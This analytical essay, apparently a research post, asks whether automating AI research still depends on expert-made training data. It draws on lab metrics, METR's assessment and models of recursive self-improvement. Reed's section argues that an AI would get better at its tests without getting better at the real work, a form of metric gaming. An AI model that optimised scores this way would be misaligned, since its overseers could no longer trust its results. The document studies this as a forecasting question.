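A lab that wants to automate AI research already employs the experts and owns their work. Forethought points out that when a model is bad at some part of the research, the lab can watch it fail in the real setting and design tasks to fix the weakness. The lab has little need for a vendor to guess what the job involves. Its code also contains years of bugs, fixes and tests, which it could turn into tasks using methods others have used on public code. However, its researchers' time is expensive, and writing rubrics takes them away from research.

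Long experiments make reinforcement learning slow as well as expensive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, measured an average of nearly 200 seconds for a single run of the code in ordinary machine-learning tasks, while software tests often take seconds. The running time for one training task is roughly

number of attempts × runs per attempt × time per run

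Sixteen attempts of 20 runs each take about 18 machine-hours if each run lasts 200 seconds. If each run took a day, they would take 320 machine-days, and the laboratory would wait almost three weeks for the scores even with all 16 attempts running at once.

Zhou and colleagues at Meta shortened each run by shrinking the data. They had models take the structure of a real task, move it to a new subject and generate a dataset of 50 to 200 examples from a hidden mathematical rule. In one case, sorting pictures of animals became grading damage to roads. They generated new data because cutting down an existing dataset would have spoiled its test set and made the published scores meaningless. The models also trained several simple solutions, whose scores served as milestones for partial credit. Runs took under 15 seconds, which made reinforcement learning practical.

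On a benchmark made from real data-science competitions, models trained this way won medals 20% to 67% more often than models that had only been fine-tuned, so skills learned on tiny datasets carried over to normal ones. The step from there to a frontier training run is much larger. Some methods that help a small model stop helping at that scale, and a model can't learn which ones from a task that finishes in 15 seconds.

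Long tasks also yield little information for the effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts pretraining, in which every token gives the model something to learn from, with reinforcement learning, in which a model may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a score. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information. If a week-long experiment fails, the score doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. An experienced researcher could often tell from the logs, so expert comments may be most useful on these tasks.

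Examples of research taste are scarce even inside a laboratory. Companies could record their researchers' screens, an option Forethought mentions, but the recordings would rarely show why someone abandoned an idea. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of data probably wouldn't be good enough. A laboratory might do better, because AI researchers work mostly on computers and leave better records than factory staff.

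### Whether experts spend less time on each useful task

Experts now spend much less time on each task that a program can score, and in some pipelines almost none. No specialist worked individually on each of the $20 coding environments or each of Cai and colleagues' research tasks. People still design the pipelines, but they do that once for thousands of tasks.

There is no sign of a similar fall in expert time for tasks that need judgement. Rubric writers described ten hours per task as normal in late 2025, and Foody used the same figure in mid-2026. Models may have made each hour more productive over that period, and laboratories may have used the gain to order harder tasks. Foody expects the next tasks to be ones that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. An expert could spend more time building one of those than building any task today, and still spend much less time per hour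 of work that the model practises.

Total demand for experts is still growing. Daniel Kang, who helped estimate the cost of data relative to compute, said in *Feeding the machine* that if the laboratories are right about where AI is heading, the need for human data will fall as models improve. *Feeding the machine* observed that the opposite seemed to be happening, with laboratories spending more on data than ever. Much of this growth comes from finance, law and office work, where few tasks existed to begin with. It is weak evidence of demand in AI research, where laboratories often build tasks themselves and don't publish how many.

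Within AI research, the fall probably applies to debugging, setting up experiments and improving small models, since programs can score all of these. Nobody has shown that a model can write useful training tasks for choosing among expensive experiments, and it isn't clear that experts have written many either.

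## What AI systems doing AI research show about their need for experts

AI companies now give much of the engineering in their research to models, while people still make most of the decisions about what to try. This could be because models have plenty of engineering data to learn from but few examples of good research judgement, because they lack information about the company's plans, or because companies prefer to keep those decisions for people. The results of AI-run research can't show which explanation is right, mainly because developers disclose so little about their models' training data.

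### What the companies measure

Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels, which run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where people play none. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 refers to work at AL4. The company put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above but none at AL5, where an AI would have to notice a problem, decide how to respond, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

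Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. None of the three measures covers where the training data came from, so Anthropic could have reached 26% with either a shrinking or a rapidly growing supply of expert data.

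OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours of failed attempts would count as a full workday.

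OpenAI's figures on human help are more useful for judging the need for experts. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A correction during a task can give the agent expert knowledge it didn't get from training. If the agents couldn't have finished without that help, they still needed experts, mainly as supervisors. Records of the corrections could also serve as training data.

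Both companies measured themselves, so an outside check is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive access to the company's private data. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. These figures come from the commentator thezvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where a shortage of expert data would presumably have appeared.

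METR's assessment is better evidence than staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR now thinks that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

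Companies have probably been buying more expert data since October 2025, as Mercor's rapid growth suggests, so the faster progress since then doesn't show that AI labour has replaced that data. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to thezvi. If METR is right, AI labour is already contributing more than he assumed, which fits his view that AI can replace much human work. But this doesn't test his claim that progress would slow only modestly if companies froze their spending on expert data.

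### Research with a fixed goal and score

Agents do especially well when people have already chosen the goal and the way to score it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test the company gives every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so comparing models is more informative than any single number.

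A company could train a model for such automatically scored tasks with few human demonstrations, as in the self-training experiments, or pay engineers to write thousands of worked examples. Either approach could produce a 52-fold speed-up.

Favaro and Clark also describe a more open-ended project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was

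share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. That is $22.50 an hour, about a fifth of Mercor's estimated price for an hour of an expert's time.

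The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. With such a clear score, an agent can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, so it needs less skill at predicting which are promising. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A researcher with good taste might have preferred a method with a lower score but a better chance of working at that scale, while the score gave the agents no reason to do so.

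Agents did worse when human researchers judged the finished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both resulting papers. They acted as expert graders, although nobody was training a model on their verdicts. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have worked on a question may be unusually hard to satisfy.

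### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from Claude Code sessions recorded between January and March 2026 when a researcher pursued an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. The researcher might have been working out why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

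These moments favour the models because Anthropic deliberately chose ones where the researcher could have done better. On another 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure applies to Mythos Preview, and that researchers make a poor choice in a fraction q of all moments. The model would then win

64% × q + 20% × (1 − q)

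of all comparisons, which reaches 50% only if researchers choose poorly about 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers probably do better than that, so they probably still have better judgement overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is encouraging but uncertain, since a sample of 129 gives each percentage a margin of error of eight or nine points.

The researchers produced the records by doing their jobs, and a model with hindsight graded these moments, so no specialist had to label them. The records also contain wrong turns, which published papers usually leave out. A company could use the same procedure for training by stopping a session at a decision, asking a model for several next steps, and rewarding the ones that a judge with hindsight prefers. That would provide some of the missing data on research taste without adding to the researchers' work.

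Training on sessions like these would still depend on people doing research, at least until records of the agents' research were good enough to replace records of people's research. The judge could also reward suggestions that merely sound sensible, because it has no record of what would have happened if the researcher had followed them. Favaro and Clark don't say whether such training contributed to the rise from 51% to 64%.

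Experiments can check some choices more objectively. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The correct answers come from completed experiments, so training and grading don't require a specialist's opinion. But someone still has to decide which ideas to compare and whether the benchmark measures anything important.

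The table shows what people contributed while the AI systems were working. It leaves out training because the companies haven't disclosed how much expert data went into any of these models.

| Research or test | What people contributed | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks | The tasks, and help with more than half of the successful ones | An AI classifier |
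| Speeding up a training program | The program and the goal | A timer and correctness checks |
| A weak model supervising a strong one | The problem and the scoring rubric | The score on that rubric |
| Kirgis and colleagues' case studies | The original research | The original authors |
| Choosing the next step | Records of their own research sessions | A Claude model that saw the outcome |

### Where researchers expect the limits

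Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so in the past. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automating AI research, and five mentioned data. One scientist at a frontier company said, "I don't see a limit necessarily other than maybe data", and thought that data determines how far self-improvement can go. Field and colleagues counted concerns about the quality or quantity of any data, so these five may not have meant data from experts.

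Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI systems would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad ones.

A PhD student argued that more data might not solve this, because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. If that is right, thousands of records from ordinary researchers might teach a model to have ordinary ideas. The model would instead need examples from the few people with exceptional judgement, or a way to learn from which ideas eventually succeeded. The student also pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to evaluate ideas, so their judgements might be unreliable training data.

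Another scientist at a frontier company expected the need for people to fall sharply once models could evaluate and rank their own answers, and human time to "drop out" as a constraint. The small models in the self-training experiments eventually declined, which gives some reason for caution. Larger models may be better at judging their own work, but a model that can check a mathematical proof can't necessarily tell whether a research question is worth a month of computing.

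The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common the views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not sample at random, and had one author identify the themes. The number of interviews that mention a constraint shows how many people thought of it, not how serious they considered it. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the recent progress, but some participants noted that strong believers in the technology are more likely to join these companies. All the interviews took place before the 2026 models came out.

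### Why success doesn't show independence from experts

An agent that designs a good experiment without help may have learned how to from experts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes two ways that expert knowledge reaches a model. First, professionals help build reinforcement learning tasks and procedures for evaluating attempts. Second, programmers direct, test and review code, including AI-written code, and some of the code they keep later becomes pretraining data. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

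Earlier models can also pass on expertise through the synthetic data used to train later ones. A company would therefore have to trace an agent's training data back through several generations of models to show that the agent's skill didn't depend on experts.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a reason to think that commissioned data matters less than this suggests. It argues that pretraining on a very large dataset creates a model's abilities, and that later training such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draws them out. As evidence, it tracks log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text the model hasn't trained on, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A lower number means better predictions. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, while the models became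 much better in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

If this account is right, an agent's research skill comes mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes. But laboratories also bought much more expert data over those years, so the improvement fits either explanation. Data that only draws out an existing ability could still be necessary for using it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, but turning that ability into modern reasoning models required further targeted training.

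### Why poor judgement may have other causes

A model may choose experiments badly because it lacks information about the project rather than training in research. Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee who says that people's advantage is still in "seeing the bigger picture". A researcher may know that another team tried the same idea last month, or that the company will soon change its model architecture. An agent that sees only one session lacks this information. Giving it access to the team's notes might help more than training it on the decisions of another thousand experts.

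Sunehag proposes making such comparisons fair by measuring how well systems perform with a given amount of work, while also fixing how much extra information they receive about the task. By that standard, a researcher with a year's experience of a project and an agent with a one-page prompt aren't taking the same test, so the agent's failure doesn't prove that it has poor judgement, although it may.

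Companies may also be keeping some decisions for people. OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. A company might want people to keep that authority for safety reasons even if its models had excellent research judgment. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its research agents produce. That fraction would be small even if the agents made these decisions, because choosing an experiment might take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

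Anthropic considers it possible, though not likely, that more data and computing power won't give current models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, Anthropic says, progress would take a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Buying more expert data would then accomplish little. Anthropic suggests that models may instead acquire research taste as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny, which they lacked for a time.

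Even a clear failure, such as the two rejected papers, doesn't show how to fix it. A laboratory would first have to find out whether the agents chose the wrong experiments, misread the results or ran out of time, and then test whether expert examples of that step helped.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A laboratory could test these explanations by giving several copies of one model the same amount of extra training compute, while varying what each copy learns from or what information it has during the test.

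| Copy | Extra training | Information during the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | General tasks that a program can check | The research session only |
| B | Research decisions scored by their outcomes | The research session only |
| C | The same decisions, explained and ranked by experts | The research session only |
| D | The same training as A | The session and the team's project notes |

All four copies would then choose between possible experiments in projects that began after their training ended. The laboratory would run the competing experiments when it had the resources and score the choices by the results. Otherwise, experienced researchers would judge the choices without knowing which copy had made them.

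If C did better than B, and improved further with more expert examples, the experts would be teaching something that outcomes alone didn't. If B and C did equally well and both beat A, the company could replace experts' explanations with records of what worked. If D did much better than A, missing information would be an important part of the problem. If none of the changes helped, the cause might be the model itself or how it learns, but the laboratory would have to try more data before concluding that.

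The test would need many decisions. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

observations, where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. If the copies choose correctly about half the time, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 400 decisions per copy, and detecting five points takes about 1,600. Giving every copy the same decisions would reduce these numbers. The laboratory could run far fewer of the large experiments for which good taste matters most, so it might have to rely on experts' judgements there.

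Comparing AI systems with people can show which group does better research, but it can't show where the AI systems' skill came from unless the training data also varies. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised trials of this kind to track automation, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared automated researchers with 28 people in August 2026.

Even the four-copy experiment would show only what additional expert data contributes, because every copy would start from a model that had already learned from experts. That is enough for a company deciding whether to renew its contracts. To find out whether it could have reached the same point without any commissioned data, the company would have to train a new model from scratch and exclude text from earlier models that had learned from such data. It could do this with a series of small models, at much less cost than repeating a frontier training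 run, and check whether the gap between models trained with and without commissioned data narrows as they get larger.

Outside evaluators could help make the results credible. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which might let them check what each copy had trained on. But Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a successful method for teaching research taste would be that kind of information. A company could still publish the four copies' scores and the hours of expert work that went into the third, without releasing the data or its methods.

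## Whether expert data still matters once AI matches human researchers

People can't demonstrate skills they don't have, so expert data will probably become less useful after AI systems match human researchers. Losing that source of improvement could slow progress. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson expects a slowdown but thinks progress would continue to accelerate. That depends on whether the loss makes each step of progress harder by about the same amount or by an increasing amount, and there is little direct evidence either way.

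Davidson divides the future into three periods. In the first, companies scale up current methods until their AIs reach parity with their human researchers. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI-made software improvements speed up AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Finally, AI learns the other jobs in the economy. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay parity, but he is more confident that it wouldn't stop the acceleration afterwards.

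He expects that even at parity, people will keep doing the parts of research with the least training data, where AI is weakest. They could also still help make demonstrations, rubrics and environments. He thinks people become obsolete only fairly deep into the explosion, so a company would still have some use for expert data after parity.

Davidson worries less about the quantity of data than about its quality and coverage. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate past success at achieving the same ability with less compute and data, so they don't depend on training sets continuing to grow. Researchers can test any number of new algorithms on the same data. This matters because, according to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress.

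### Data better than the best experts can supply

Most past improvements have raised data quality towards what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, meaning the best data a company could easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Filtering removes web pages far below this ceiling, and a leading researcher's demonstration is close to it. These methods all extract skill that already exists. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

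Beyond the level of human experts, AI has to construct better data itself. For example, a model could think for hours about a problem that it would normally answer in a minute, and its successor could then learn to give the better answer quickly. This is the idea behind iterated distillation and amplification. Producing data this way uses computing power that could have gone to experiments, whereas an expert can simply write down what they know.

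Experts can help train a model to exceed their own ability, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An engineer can ask a model to speed up a program that nobody knows how to make faster, and then time the result. If the model succeeds, the record of its work is better than any demonstration the engineer could have written. Experts can therefore remain useful for setting problems after their own demonstrations stop being useful, provided they can still tell which problems matter and whether a solution is right.

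Davidson expects a one-time slowdown in progress when data quality passes the ceiling. He thinks the effect may be small, since data in many areas has been getting closer to the ceiling for years and software progress in those areas has plausibly not slowed. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with this. But the estimate is only weak evidence about what happens when experts have nothing left to teach, because companies could still hire experts throughout that period.

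### Techniques that no human has written about

Davidson calls his other brake the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, the existing human text would not cover it, and models that need many examples to learn would understand it less well. A company's AI could therefore match human researchers at using today's techniques, but fall behind them again once the company invents better ones.

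The AI could write a paper about its discovery, but a model that needs thousands of varied examples wouldn't learn much from one paper. The AI would also have to write tutorials, worked problems and code, which takes computing power. People also start learning new techniques without years of experience in them. Davidson expects AI eventually to become much better than people at learning them, because thousands of copies can practise at once.

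Hiring experts wouldn't help much with a technique that AI has just invented, because no human is an expert in it yet. A company could pay people to study the technique and explain it, but they would be learning from the AI's own notes.

Davidson would be surprised if the two brakes together made the explosion take more than twice as long, but he gives no calculation for this guess.

### When a handicap stops acceleration

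In Davidson's example, AI would normally take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the first step would take six months and the second would take one and a half. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

A longer series makes the assumption easier to see. Suppose that equal improvements in AI take 12 months, then 8, then 5.3, with each step taking two thirds as long as the last. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

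12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

The table shows how different handicaps change the series. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Handicap from lack of data | Length of the first four steps, in months | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 36 months |
| 50% on the first step only | 18, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 42 months |
| 50% on every step | 18, 12, 8, 5.3 | 54 months |
| Starts at zero, compounds by 25% a step | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 | 72 months |
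| Starts at zero, compounds by 50% a step | 12, 12, 12, 12 | None |

Davidson is right that a constant handicap leaves acceleration intact. It multiplies the length of every step by 1.5, so each step is still two thirds as long as the one before. His essay also describes a one-time delay, which slows progress even less because the handicap disappears once companies develop learning methods good enough to master new techniques.

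A lack of expert data can stop progress from accelerating if the slowdown it causes compounds. If each step would normally take a fraction q of the time of the last, and the slowdown grows by a factor of h at each step, progress accelerates only if q × h is less than one. When q is two thirds, a slowdown that grows by 50% per step makes every step take the same time, and one that grows faster makes each step take longer than the last.

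Published estimates leave a smaller margin. Chan and colleagues calculate from historical data on three fields of AI research that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. The pace of progress would then increase tenfold in about 17 months. On those figures, a constant 50% handicap would stretch that to about 26 months, but one that compounded by 31% with each doubling would prevent any acceleration.

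The 76% is uncertain because it depends on r, the return to research effort, which measures whether a growing automated workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress accelerates if r is above one. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the fields the 90% interval includes values below one. If r were 1.2 and the difficulty of finding improvements were unchanged, a handicap that compounded by only 15% per doubling would end the acceleration.

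Even if Davidson is right that data won't be a problem, AI progress might not keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers it implausible that research can be split among any number of researchers, as the standard models assume.

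### Would the handicap keep growing?

The handicap from missing human writing should grow for a while and then level off, because at most all of the relevant writing can be missing. Suppose half of what AI researchers need to know is missing from human text after one new paradigm, three quarters after two, and seven eighths after three. If having no relevant human text would double the length of a step, the series of 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months becomes 18, 14, 10 and 6.9. The total is at most 63 months, a little under twice the original 36. In this example the handicap grows, but each step is still shorter than the last, and Davidson's guess about the total delay holds.

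The cost of constructing better data has no such obvious limit. Each generation might need longer thinking, harder problems and more careful checks than the last. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter argues that progress has depended on a series of new data sources, from pretraining text to human preference data to RL environments, and that many of these are approaching diminishing returns. The commenter expects laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI research is automated. An automated workforce would then have to improve on that work with each new generation.

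However, historical estimates of r already include some of this difficulty. If good data became harder to find each year during the period those estimates cover, they already reflect the resulting slowdown, and only a further increase in difficulty would be an additional obstacle. Davidson also considers a scenario in which data gets steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling and then stops getting harder, so that progress accelerates more than the old trend suggests. He finds an abrupt, one-time slowdown more likely.

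The estimates may also be too optimistic. They measure research labour by the number of people who published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone who improved training data without publishing. If this unpublished work grew faster than the number of authors, progress required more labour than the estimates include, and the true r is lower.

The self-training experiments give the most direct evidence on constructed data, and their results are mixed. AlphaGo Zero kept improving, but the small language models got worse after a few rounds, which looks more like a handicap that compounds. Better-designed training loops did help the language models, though, and AI researchers would constantly redesign their methods during an intelligence explosion.

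For work that a program can check, the handicap seems more likely to stay constant or level off than to keep compounding. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI research has an advantage over fields such as biology, because AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress.

Research taste is the most likely exception. One reader of Davidson's essay replied that taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, so AI would need to acquire it from few examples. The reader added that a real acceleration might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Each new paradigm makes some old judgements about which experiments are promising obsolete, and nobody can run thousands of frontier-sized experiments to form new ones. Whether this problem would compound depends on how fast AI gets better at learning, which no existing estimate of r measures.

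### Reed's case for a longer delay

Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks data will cause much more delay than Davidson expects. He told Transformer that better sample efficiency can't help where the data doesn't exist, as with the unwritten skills of AI research. He thinks delays in recording those skills and in learning how to use the recordings could lengthen the process by several years.

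Most of this argument is about matching human researchers, but Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms. This doubt is more damaging to Davidson's view, because Davidson is counting on them to invent learning methods that need less data. If they can't, they will still need large amounts of data for every new technique.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He says an AI shut in a data centre would get better at its tests without getting better at the work they are meant to measure.

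Reed assumes that people need practice to get good at most things. The internet contains the actual work of programming, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. For example, he says Claude can write convincingly about strategy in Dominion, a popular card game, but isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games.

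A company might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed thinks the AI couldn't judge whether its simulations were any good. He notes that even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions to the SWE-bench benchmark that automatic graders accept. He also argues, in a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information, such as whether customers will like a new restaurant, doesn't exist until people respond to the real thing, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply it. He admits that parts of his case are guesswork.

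Davidson replies that AI only has to discover a good way of learning. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. The Transformer, developed for text, also works for images and robot control. A company could develop learning methods on mathematics and code, test them on accounting software or World of Warcraft, and keep only those that also work there. The company would then need far less real data for each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

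Reed doubts that anyone could choose between learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's examples partly support him, since the researchers who adapted the Transformer to images had real images to test it on. But they needed only a test set and didn't have to deploy the model throughout the economy first. A modest sample of real work might therefore be enough to choose the algorithm, although teaching it each job would take more data.

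This dispute has limited bearing on AI research, because Reed makes an exception for coding. An AI company uses its own coding tools, so it can see whether a new model helps. The same is true of many research tools. Even where Reed is right, companies would most need records of real work and its results, which they could get from their customers without hiring experts to write examples.

### Where data enters the feedback loop

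Davidson and Reed both argue informally. Cunningham and colleagues set out a model that shows where a data shortage would have its effect. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They call this the core feedback loop. With other inputs fixed, acceleration sustains itself if

ε_direct + ε_research × ε_capability > 1

Each ε is an elasticity. ε_capability is the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, and ε_research is the percentage rise in the rate of new discoveries from a 1% rise in capabilities. ε_direct covers the other ways past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The total has to exceed one because efficiency must grow by a larger percentage each year, so when efficiency has doubled, the improvement per year must have more than doubled.

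Data affects this condition indirectly, by helping to determine ε_capability. In the model, capabilities depend on data, algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If data is scarce and nothing else can replace it, better algorithms raise capabilities by less.

The constant-elasticity formula shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, with data fixed and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, data's share rose from 5% to 84% as everything else grew a hundredfold. A further 1% improvement in everything else would then raise capabilities by only 0.16%, compared with 0.95% at the start. These gains would keep shrinking, which would eventually stop any acceleration that relied on the core loop. With an elasticity of 2, data would instead matter less and less as everything else grew.

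Cunningham and colleagues think ε_capability has been roughly constant, because scores on a general index of AI capabilities have risen steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. But companies also collected more and better data as they bought more compute, so this trend doesn't show what would happen if the supply of good data stopped growing.

The supply of data might also grow because of the acceleration. In an extended version of the model, better AI increases a company's revenue, the revenue pays for more data, and the data makes the AI better. The strength of this extra loop is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% better AI, multiplied by the percentage rise in capabilities from 1% more data. If these were 0.5 and 0.3, the loop would add 0.15, enough to raise the total above the threshold of one if the core loop had a strength of 0.9.

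This assumes that data grows in proportion to revenue. If the data has to come from a few human experts, a company with twice the revenue might mostly pay them higher rates. The loop would be stronger if AI made the data, since the company could then spend extra revenue on computing power to make more of it.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising training programs while its progress in law or medicine stayed steady, perhaps because data from those fields was scarce.

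Davidson and Reed could therefore both be partly right. Davidson's software explosion needs faster progress in narrow capabilities, while most of Reed's examples, from running a restaurant to negotiating with the Houthis, require broad ones. If Reed is right about those examples, the explosion could still happen, but it would have less effect on the outside world at first.

The boundary also exists within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think agents might keep making measurable improvements to algorithms but remain poor at major breakthroughs, including ones that would let AI learn efficiently in new settings. Davidson expects those breakthroughs to end the paradigm tax. But a narrow system might make such a breakthrough while trying to raise a benchmark score, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

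If AI can improve only one of two processes necessary for research, the result may be a temporary "growth spurt", because the other process still takes as many resources as before. Expert data could prolong the spurt if training on it enabled the AI to improve the other process too.

A METR experiment gives some sign of such limits. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The result comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether more training data would have helped.

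More copies of the same AI may not make up for a skill it lacks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. If a lack of examples prevents AI from learning to choose large experiments, cheaper and faster copies would increase the amount of work done but not the share of tasks AI can do.

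### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate roughly how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.

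On these figures, the process sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%. That much extra effort improves algorithms by about 15%, which is just enough to gain another point.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up at the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and they consider it very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up.

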